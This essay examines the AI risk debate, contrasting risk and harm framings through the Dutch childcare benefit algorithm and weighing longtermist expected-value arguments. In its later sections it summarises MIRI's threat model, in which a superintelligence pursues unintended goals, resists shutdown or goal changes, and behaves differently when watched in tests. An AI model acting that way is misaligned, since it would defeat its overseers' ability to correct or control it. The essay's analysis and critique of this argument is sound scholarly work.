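# Ideology in the AI Risk Debate: How Talk of Risk and Harm Decides Whose Concerns Count

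## What risk, harm, framing and ideology mean

The AI risk debate is the argument among researchers, companies, campaigners and governments over what dangers artificial intelligence (AI) poses, how serious they are and who should address them. AI covers machine-based systems that perform tasks that normally take human intelligence, from scoring a benefits claim to writing software. Some people in the debate worry most about future systems that escape human control. Others worry most about systems that already cause people to lose money, work or liberty, and still others think the real danger is moving too slowly or letting a rival country get ahead. They disagree partly about facts and partly about words. "Risk" and "harm" sound similar but lead to different questions, and people on every side accuse the others of "ideology", which can be either a neutral description or an insult.

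### One system, two descriptions

For several years the Dutch tax authority used a computer program to help decide which childcare benefit claims looked wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it the "risk classification model" and explains that it scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* reports that from 2013 each claimant had a score between 0 and 1, and that even the officials who handled the files did not understand what produced the score.

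Someone could describe the system in terms of risk as follows. A state that pays childcare benefit will pay some of it to the wrong people. It cannot inspect every file, so it ranks them and inspects the top of the list. The ranking will contain mistakes, which may affect some groups more often than others, and a competent manager measures both problems and reduces them with better data or a second reviewer.

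The same system can also be described as a harm. In 2014 the authority summoned Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent their allowance on childcare. They sent the details. The authority asked for more documents without saying which ones, then stopped the allowance and demanded back €7,000, then €9,000, then €5,000. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately accused. The scandal brought down the government.

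Both descriptions could be entirely accurate. But in the risk version, the treasury could lose money, and a manager solves the problem by improving the model. In the harm version, a named couple has already lost money because of what someone did, and the story ends with repayment, a resignation or the model being scrapped.

The word "risk" can also change its target. In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had cited discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling and urged a halt. The risk was now the profiling rather than the claimant, as it had been in 2013. In Australia's similar Robodebt scandal, the government pursued welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reproduces the commission's description of people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", which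 includes both the government's risk (the off-chance) and the recipients' harm (the trauma).

### Risk

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical uses of the word: the unwanted event, its cause, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of deciding with known odds. The product of probability and severity is now the standard meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. It entered risk analysis through a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

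People who argue about AI often switch between these uses. In "AI is an existential risk", "risk" means a cause, while in "The risk of extinction is five per cent" it means a probability. The Dutch score was also only a probability. It reflected how likely a claim was to be wrong, and did not account for the harm an accusation would do to the family if the claim was right.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) traces the history of the word "risk" alongside insurance and explains how legal thinking distinguishes it from harm. Risk concerns losses that have not happened yet. It applies to populations more than to individuals, it is easier to quantify, and lawyers use the term when nobody can clearly trace an injury to an act. Risk also involves choice. Unlike a danger, it is something people take, usually to get something in return. So a government that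 sets out to manage a system's risks has typically already assumed that somebody will use the system. Kaminski calls the decision to treat AI harms as risks "a choice with consequences", and one consequence is that risk rules rarely compensate injured people.

Kaminski does not conclude that lawmakers should drop the approach, which she thinks may in many ways be a good-enough fit. Risk regulation can also be restrictive. She counts as risk regulation the American rules that keep new medicines and nuclear reactors out of general use until someone has shown that they are safe enough. Focusing on future harm also makes prevention possible. A court can compensate a family for a false accusation, but compensation is impossible after extinction, which partly explains why people who fear extinction speak of risk.

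### Harm

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg works from the orthodox view in law that to harm people is to invade their interests. You have an interest in something when you stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Interests in this sense include health, enough money to live on, and long-range projects such as raising a family. Feinberg holds that harm can also reach people other than the direct victim. An injury to a child harms a parent who has a stake in the child's welfare, but not a stranger who merely pities the child.

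Feinberg adds in a footnote that only human beings, singly or in organisations, can *invade* an interest. An earthquake causes enormous harm in the everyday sense, but it wrongs nobody. "Harm" in its legal sense implies that someone did it, which explains much of the word's force in politics. It also means that "the algorithm harmed them" is incomplete. A program can no more invade an interest than an earthquake can, so the listener is entitled to ask which official or company is responsible.

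Whether someone is worse off depends on the comparison. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, sets out the counterfactual test, by which an event harms you overall if things go worse for you than they would have without it. The Jansens clearly meet this test. But suppose a clerk with a grudge would have sent them the same demands by hand the next morning. The test then implies that the program did the family no harm, because they would have been no better off without it, and that seems wrong. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, instead defends a comparison with how the person fared before. That counts the Jansens as harmed but has trouble with an applicant whom a program wrongly refuses a first loan, because she is no poorer than she was the day before. Other philosophers drop the comparison and count being badly off as a harm in itself. It is therefore safest to define harm loosely, as a setback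 to someone's interests, usually judged against how they would otherwise have fared.

The choice of baseline matters outside philosophy. Kaminski notes that promoters of AI systems present them as potentially less biased than human decision makers, which makes a human decision the baseline. If a given system is less biased, a person it treats unfairly may be no worse off under the counterfactual test, but will probably still feel wronged.

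Courts also distinguish between risk and harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), one of Kaminski's examples, a credit agency had kept inaccurate files on consumers. The US Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm was not enough of an injury to sue over, so consumers whose inaccurate files had never left the agency could not claim damages.

Official bodies have tried to define these terms consistently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates "AI incidents", where harm has occurred, from "AI hazards", which are potential dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, likewise defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. In practice, usage is less consistent. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) found a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes"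 as a harm, and a Google DeepMind paper that uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. They suspect that companies talk about speculative risks so that they can discuss safety without answering for damage they have done. Some companies may do this, but the op-ed offers no evidence about motives, and Microsoft made the opposite error by calling a missing fail-safe a harm when it is at most a risk. Pownall and Kanayama also misuse the word "risk" when they define risks as impacts that "will occur", since many never do.

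Neither vocabulary is supported by good data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms is still limited for most risks.

### Framing

Choosing "risk" or "harm" is one instance of framing, and the standard account comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out, so that a particular problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy come to the fore. Entman's example is American news during the cold war. Reporters picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause and atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A text need not cover all four functions, and one sentence can cover several. Applied to the Dutch case they come out like this:

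| Function | Fraud as the problem | False accusation as the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The state pays out money on wrong claims | The state accuses innocent parents |
| Cause | Careless or dishonest claimants | A discriminatory model and the officials who relied on it |
| Moral judgement | Cheats take from honest taxpayers | The authority treated people unjustly |
| Remedy | Better targeting, recovery of debts | Compensation, a ban on such models |

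Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked subjects to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. The subjects chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent, but when the researchers described it as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it.

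What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage presented the choice as war now or sanctions with war likely later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. People can disagree strongly within the same frame. Engineers and auditors, for example, may argue bitterly over how accurate a fraud model should be while nobody proposes going without one. Entman also cautions, though critics of AI discourse often forget it, that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to influence readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

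Three framings dominate the argument over AI. In the existential-risk framing, the main problem is human extinction or loss of human control. In the present-harm framing, it is the injuries that AI systems and their makers already cause to identifiable people. In the growth-and-rivalry framing, it is slow development or defeat by a rival country. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes a similar division into proponents of existential risk, critical AI scholars and "accelerationists", who want to unleash the technology. However, the paper draws on manifesto-style texts, which exaggerate, and most people who work on AI hold some mixture of these views.

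Framings are ways of presenting an issue. They are easy to confuse with two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is associated with catastrophic risk, and AI ethics with fairness, rights and accountability, but their memberships overlap, and a safety researcher can write a paper about discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes contributions from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have warned about loss of control, and from Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, whose work is closer to AI ethics. Its contributors differ over how severe the risks may become, but it records a high degree of agreement on its core findings.

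### Ideology

The word "ideology" has two senses, which Freeden (1998), in *Ideology*, describes as split "almost irreconcilably". In the neutral sense, an ideology is a shared set of beliefs and values that makes some political arrangements seem natural. Liberalism and nationalism are examples, as is the conviction that markets should set the pace of new technology. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, compare ideologies to simplified maps of the social world that also mark where one ought to go. In the critical sense, an ideology also serves the powerful, typically by misrepresenting how things are. Buchanan and Levinson give the example of sexist ideology, which presents inequality between men and women as natural.

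From here on, "ideology" has the neutral sense unless the text says "critical". The distinction matters because writers on AI use both senses. Ferri and Gloerich's *Risk and Harm* uses the word in something close to the neutral sense when it compares the ideological positions of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and the Distributed AI Research institute, which concentrates on ongoing harm. The academic special issue that Hendrix discusses with its contributors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* is titled "Ideologies of AI and the Consolidation of Power", which uses the critical sense. A writer confuses the two if she shows that a view rests on assumptions and values, as every political view does, and then argues as if she had shown that it serves the powerful.

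McGrath's *The Insidious Ambiguity of “Ideology”* makes a case against using the neutral sense at all. McGrath argues that blending the word's specialised meanings has produced a colloquial one in which all thinking is ideological and everyone is an ideologue, and that this is untenable and bad for political argument. The worry is fair, but it applies less to the narrower usage here, which covers shared political outlooks and excludes arithmetic, measurements and whether a given family owed €7,000.

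### From exposing an assumption to refuting a claim

Showing that a view is ideological does not show that it is false. This is true of both senses of the word, but people tend to forget it when they use the critical sense.

Buchanan and Levinson borrow three ways of criticising an ideology from the philosopher Raymond Geuss. An epistemic critique faults how people came to form and accept the beliefs, a functional critique faults the effects of accepting them, and a genetic critique faults where they came from. All three turn up in arguments about AI. Someone might object that the odds of extinction are guesswork (epistemic), that talk of a race with China helps companies escape regulation (functional), or that researchers who find bias in algorithms were committed to finding it before they looked (genetic). Even if all three objections are correct, AI might still cause extinction, China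 might still be ahead, and the algorithm might still be biased. The epistemic objection is the most damaging of the three, but it shows only that a belief lacks support.

In the Dutch case, the belief that some parents file wrong claims is surely true, but it also helped make a harsh system seem like common sense. A true belief can do this as well as a false one, and perhaps better.

Some critical theorists define ideology as involving misrepresentation, so when they call a belief ideological, they imply that it misleads. But they need evidence that the belief misrepresents the world before they can call it ideological, so the label can't be used as evidence that the belief misleads.

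Motives are relevant to trust. If the head of an AI company says that a danger does or does not exist, and outsiders cannot check, the company's interest is a good reason to discount the statement and look for other evidence, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

Critics of ideology also live in the societies they criticise, and Buchanan and Levinson ask how these critics can know that their own claims are free of distortion. People can sometimes see past the ideology around them, as the first British abolitionists did when they recognised that slavery was wrong despite living amid racist ideology. Buchanan's explanation is partly that people who first challenge an accepted arrangement tend to be well enough placed to survive the disapproval. Buchanan and Levinson think that theorists of ideology still lack a convincing general solution to the problem.

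## How a definition of risk decides who is counted

A government that can afford only one of two AI policies needs some way to rank them. If it treats risk as probability multiplied by severity, it will usually work out how much loss each policy prevents and choose the larger figure. The calculation is a sum over everyone the government has decided to count:

value of a policy = Σ (weight × probability × loss)

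The loss is how much the bad event would harm a person, measured here in fractions of a life. The probability is how much the policy lowers that person's chance of suffering the event. The weight is how much a loss to that person matters compared with the same loss to someone else, and a government that treats everyone alike sets every weight at 1. You multiply the three for each person and add up the results.

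The multiplication is neutral, but somebody has to supply the numbers and the list of people. According to *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, danger is real but risk is a social construction, and whoever controls its definition controls which solution looks rational. On that account, defining risk is "an exercise in power". Changing the numbers or the list of people can easily reverse the ranking of risks.

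### A worked example

This example uses fictional figures, but real ones would go through the same steps. Policies A and B cost the same, and every weight is 1. Policy A repairs a benefits system like the Dutch one and prevents 200,000 wrongful denials. If each denial is a twentieth as bad as a death, A is worth 200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000 lives. Policy B lowers the chance that an AI catastrophe kills all 8 billion people by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives.

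A wins narrowly. Each later row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| B lowers the risk by one in 100,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Losses to poor people count triple | 30,000 | 8,000 to 24,000 |
| Only documented kinds of harm count | 10,000 | 0 |
| Only physical harm counts | 0 | 8,000 |
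| 10¹⁶ future lives also count | 10,000 | 10 billion |

A leads in the top row only if B lowers the risk of extinction by less than 1.25 in a million, and nobody can estimate the odds of extinction finely enough to tell 1.25 in a million from 1 in a million. If B lowers the risk by one in 100,000, it is worth eight times as much as A, even when no unborn people are counted. So someone who is more worried about extinction, and thinks B would lower the risk by more, can rank B first without accepting longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

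*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts existential risk this century at about one in six, and a 2008 conference whose attendees gave a median estimate of 19 per cent. A risk reduction of one in 100,000 looks modest next to these estimates, but they are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only AI.

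That is why some people want to count only documented harms, which reduces B to zero. The rule makes sense as a way to stop people from winning any argument about priorities by multiplying an invented probability by 8 billion. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, complains that large hypothetical numbers look neutral while directing attention away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. But zero is also an estimate, and a very confident one. The same rule would have put the probability of a reactor meltdown at zero until the first one happened. Policy A doesn't strictly meet the rule either, because the 200,000 denials are also in the future, and officials have documented only earlier denials of the same kind.

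Tripling the weight on losses to poor people takes A to 30,000, assuming that all the claimants are poor. Many of the 8 billion people whom B protects are also poor, so a consistent official has to triple their losses too. Even if everyone on Earth were poor, B would reach only 24,000, so extra weight for the poor never reduces A's lead. The weight could count the same thing twice, though, because losing an allowance does more damage to a poor family than to a rich one, and the 0.05 may already reflect that. A priority weight adds the claim that a loss of the same size matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off.

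The 0.05 is also open to challenge, and at 0.04 the two policies tie. Counting only the claimant is another choice. If each denial harms a partner and a child as much as the claimant, A's total triples without any special weighting. Some definitions of safety would leave the claimants out altogether. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, explain that the engineering discipline of system safety has for decades worked to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. On that definition, a wrongful denial adds nothing to the sum unless it makes somebody ill. Governments and researchers increasingly call this definition too narrow for AI and want it to cover systemic harms, meaning the ways AI can reproduce existing disadvantage.

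Some people would reject the formula because it treats a false accusation and a flood as interchangeable if they cause equal harm, although the accusation is a wrong committed by the state and the flood is no one's act. Thorstad lists several objections of this kind to longtermist reasoning, including appeals to rights and the view that duties to repair past wrongs take precedence over benefits to the far future. Someone who holds such a view may favour A regardless of the totals.

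### Counting people who do not exist yet

The last row of the table comes from a calculation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2013 and Thorstad reconstructs. Bostrom supposes that Earth will have a population of one billion for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He calls the scenario conservative because it leaves out settlement in space and minds that run as software. On this estimate, reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

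Policy B lowers the risk by one in a million. With 10¹⁶ people in the sum, that is worth 10 billion lives, a million times as much as policy A. B would tie with A even if it lowered the risk by only one in a trillion. Tripling a weight or doubling the badness of a denial doesn't change the ranking, because whoever included the 10¹⁶ people has already settled it.

Whether future lives belong in the sum is a moral question. On what philosophers call the neutral view, making new happy people is neither good nor bad, so the loss of future lives through extinction adds nothing to the sum. The choice between "harm" and "risk" matters too. If a harm is a setback to someone's interests, it is hard to say whom extinction harms beyond the people it kills, because people who never exist have no interests. An argument that rests on future lives is much easier to state in terms of risk and expected value.

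People who do count future lives face another objection, usually called fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates it with a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a person from malaria, and the other funds speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Multiplying probability by value favours the physics, even if the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the donor will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. Most people find this conclusion absurd, and many philosophers treat it as a reason to reject any theory that implies it.

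The reply is that every alternative also has absurd results. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and keeps making offers on the same terms. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten at almost no extra risk, so refusing any one of them seems silly. But after 50,000 trades, your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has a probability of less than one in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

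If each trade is an improvement, and improvements add up, then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a theory has to either accept this (they call such theories reckless), say that at some point no prize is big enough to justify a tiny extra risk (timid), or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The natural way to be timid is to cap value, so that beyond some point more happy years or more happy people add almost nothing. But then how much good you can do depends on how close the world already is to the cap, which depends on matters like how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds this stranger than fanaticism. He also doubts our instincts about small probabilities, since jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

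*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas with another way out. It treats the formula as a tool that fails when values get huge and should then be set aside. Most people do roughly this anyway, but it leaves officials without a rule for when to set the formula aside, and that decision will often amount to choosing between A and B. Still, the fanaticism objection is weaker against Policy B than it looks, because a chance of one in a million is far larger than one in 10¹⁰⁰, and someone who would never fund the physics could reasonably take the former seriously.

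Thorstad's own objection is more damaging because he accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count and that expected value is the right measure, and disputes the multiplication. Humanity risks extinction in every century, so surviving this one does not secure 10¹⁶ lives. If the risk per century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*) raised to the power *N*. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Estimates for the present century are about a hundred thousand times higher. Cutting the total risk over those billion years by even one-millionth of a percentage point therefore requires an enormous cut in the risk per century, most of which people alive now can't bring about.

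This changes what Policy B is worth. Suppose the population stays at 8 billion, people live for a hundred years, and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about four more, with 32 billion more lives. Adding the people alive now makes 40 billion, and one-millionth of that is 40,000 lives. B is still worth more than A, but four times as much rather than a million times. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, B is worth 800,000 lives.

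The more dangerous you think the future is, the less future life you can expect to save by preventing a catastrophe now. Thorstad shows this effect in a published estimate of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes. One version of the estimate was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he adds a background risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for good global health charities. A background risk of 1 per cent leaves the original figures almost unchanged.

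Defenders of the large numbers can answer that the danger is temporary. According to the Time of Perils Hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, so getting through this century would secure a vast future. The hypothesis may be true, but in Bostrom's scenario it is a forecast about ten million centuries, and the case for counting 10¹⁶ lives depends on it as much as on the moral premise that those lives matter.

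### Near-term, speculative, safe

Most people in the AI debate never write out a sum like this. They use words that set its terms, so nobody has to defend a number. Calling a danger speculative puts its probability near zero, and calling one set of problems "safety" suggests that the others injure nobody.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticise nearly all the common labels in the AI risk debate. "Near-term" is inaccurate for bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can belittle the people who work on them by suggesting that they are short-sighted. "Long-term" is also inaccurate, because it usually refers to the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want, and Bristow and colleagues think this may cause significant harm within a decade if it has not done so already. The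 label also makes those who adopt it sound more far-sighted than everyone else.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that dividing AI concerns into near-term and long-term causes trouble because it combines four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. A crude scoring program in use today, for example, could entrench inequality for generations, so its technology would be near-term but its effects long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected cases like this because they fit neither label.

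The labels also make people misunderstand each other's arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now, which the survey did not address.

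"Real" and "speculative" are worse, because "real" can mean either that something has happened or that it is a genuine possibility. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* contrasts wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, which it calls the real threat, with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". The arrests have happened and human extinction has not, but neither have next year's floods. Calling extinction "imagined" suggests that it is impossible. That may be true, but it requires an argument about probability. Prunkl and Whittlestone instead treat certainty as a scale, which at least leaves open how certain each danger is.

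The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* answers the charge that speculation feeds hype by defending only speculation about futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and the societies that will use it. This standard would rule out much writing about superintelligence, and also some confident predictions that little will change.

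Bristow and colleagues object to using "safety" and "ethics" as names for two research communities. If "safety" refers only to extinction, then a biased police system is not a matter of safety, even for the person it gets arrested. "Ethics" is misleading because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy, so the people on the "safety" side are doing ethics as well. The word also tends to be reduced to a checklist of faults in models, such as bias and unfairness. They object to "alignment" too, the word safety researchers use for making AI do what people want. They think it is a euphemism to call a program "misaligned" when it wrecks someone's credit score.

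These names affect who gets money and influence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that the field attracts grants and has growing influence with policymakers, although nobody has agreed what makes a topic part of it. The paper defines AI safety as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would make Policy A as much a safety policy as Policy B. That definition fits the ordinary meaning of "safety", but it would leave people who work on extinction without a short name for what they do, so they would soon invent one. Bristow and colleagues have the same difficulty. They criticise the labels but still need names for the two camps, so they use the capitalised terms "Ethics" and "Alignment" as names for stereotypes.

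### "Frontier AI"

The term "frontier AI" entered policy talk in 2023, and Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces its history. As an adjective, "frontier" used to mean pioneering, and when "frontier AI" appeared in Chinese and Western news reports in 2018, it was neutral or admiring. In July 2023 a group of researchers, a few of them from OpenAI, defined frontier AI as highly capable models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. By September the British government had adopted nearly the same definition and renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce after the term.

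Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation, complained before that year's AI Safety Summit that OpenAI had coined the term, that the government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The 2018 reports show that he was wrong about who coined the term. His point about the agenda still holds, because it depends on who wrote the definition that governments adopted.

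Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, object to the frontier metaphor. They argue that Americans used the idea as permission to take land from the people who lived on it, and that AI companies now use it in a similar way. Gold miners in the 1840s trespassed on public land and staked private claims there. AI companies train models on copyrighted material without settled legal grounds, and OpenAI paid Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to sort through descriptions of murder and child abuse. The metaphor makes growth seem harmless because the people it harms are out of sight. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, also wants the term rejected.

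The essay's history and its complaints about the companies are sound, but it does not show that the word "frontier" contributes much. Uber and Airbnb, which Schneier and Sanders also mention, got round local taxi and hotel laws without using the term "frontier AI". The metaphor has also had other uses, as in the name of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which they call the internet's most important civil liberties organisation.

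The definition is a bigger problem than the metaphor. Only a highly capable model can count as frontier AI, so the Dutch fraud score could never have qualified, no matter how many families it ruined. That is harmless if other laws protect those families. The Center for Data Innovation argues that they should, with frontier laws covering mass casualties and billion-dollar damage and separate rules covering discrimination. The exclusion becomes harmful when people use "frontier AI" to mean AI policy as a whole. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends the term for the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not be limited to them. Even this use differs from the 2023 definition, which is about danger, because a model that rivals overtake is no longer among the most advanced but is still as dangerous as before.

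## What the existential-risk framing assumes

The 2023 definition of frontier AI covered severe threats to public safety in general. The existential-risk framing is narrower, and three texts published between 2023 and 2025 show the assumptions it requires.

The earliest is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories worried about propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and they also wanted liability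 for harm that AI causes. They cited as evidence a 2021 critique of large language models that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote, although she is one of the framing's best-known critics. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged in its answers to common questions that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter.

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. Its signatories want reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. People who disagree about much else, including whether to keep building AI, can sign a statement that short. But it doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, an omission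 that an AI professor who had met many of the signatories complained about in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*.

The longest and starkest text is *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has spent two decades studying how to control advanced AI. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability, because once computers can do a task at all, they soon do it far better than people. It also argues that a system that carries out long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing its goals through setbacks, and that developers do not choose those goals directly. They train a network until its behaviour looks right, but cannot check what goals it has learned. A superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at everything, would therefore probably have goals nobody intended and outcompete people for energy and materials.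 MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building one.

### Everyone as the victim, AI as the cause

The victim in all three texts is humanity as a whole. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) finds the same habit in Russell's work on controlling AI, and objects that it assumes human interests are "universal, neutral, and conflict-free". The assumption is close to right for extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike and benefit almost nobody. But the signatories of the pause letter also ask whether "we" should automate away all the jobs, and the owners of the machines may well answer differently from the workers. People's interests also differ over prevention. A ban on advanced AI might harm a patient waiting for a new drug far more than a healthy person, even if it saves both from the same catastrophe.

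Treating AI as the cause raises the question of who is to blame. On Feinberg's account of harm, only people can invade an interest, so if an AI system killed someone, a person or company would be responsible. MIRI compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that takes its opponent's pieces without hating them. MIRI argues that such a system would resist being shut down or having its goals changed, whatever those goals were, because either would make them harder to reach. People would matter little to it.

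Grba objects to Nick Bostrom's earlier version of this argument because he sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue one goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. MIRI's version doesn't depend on that assumption. Power helps with nearly any purpose, so the system only has to be competent and persistent. The step from competence to persistence is easier to attack. MIRI thinks that skill at long tasks and stubborn pursuit of a goal are essentially the same thing, but a company might build agents that work hard and still stop when told.

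Both of the longer texts criticize the companies. MIRI writes that the industry's work on controlling superintelligence often seems "a fig leaf to ward off regulation", and the pause letter's signatories do not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide. The one-sentence statement names no company, which may be one reason the companies' chief executives could sign it.

### One chance

Most technologies become safe because engineers study failures and change the design. MIRI argues that this can't work for superintelligence, because a failure would kill everyone who could learn from it. Developers can test weaker systems, but a system that has no chance of taking over may behave differently from one that does. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. It concludes that developers will have to solve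 many problems on the "first critical try".

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does not support this assumption. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, points to COVID-19 and the scientists who worried about the atomic bomb before it existed. Both examples show why people should prepare early, but humanity survived the pandemic and the bomb, and the survivors could write better rules.

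Whether there is only one chance depends largely on how quickly AI becomes dangerous. If AI systems go from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, nobody will have time to learn much. If they become dangerous over several years, smaller disasters will probably come first. Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, long expected fairly gradual progress and thought that developers would make AI safe. In September 2026, Semafor reported that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". So someone can expect gradual progress and still be very worried. MIRI doubts that such warnings would be enough, because governments may not act on them, especially once their economies depend on AI.

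### How likely is likely enough

Supporters of the framing want action even if extinction is unlikely, though many of them think it is quite likely.

| Who and when | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, August 2023 | 10% to 90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat", with no date |
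| MIRI's research leaders, 2025 | Over 90% | Extinction, unless governments respond aggressively and soon |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | Human extinction, with no date |

MIRI quotes Leike's figure and Hinton's 2024 figure. Semafor reported Hinton's later figure, which he called "not unreasonable". Hubinger's appears in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

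The figures describe different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. Hinton's two estimates are also far apart, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate any of these numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the objection that people who give such odds are offering "their gut feeling". The objection is fair, although a figure near zero would also be a guess.

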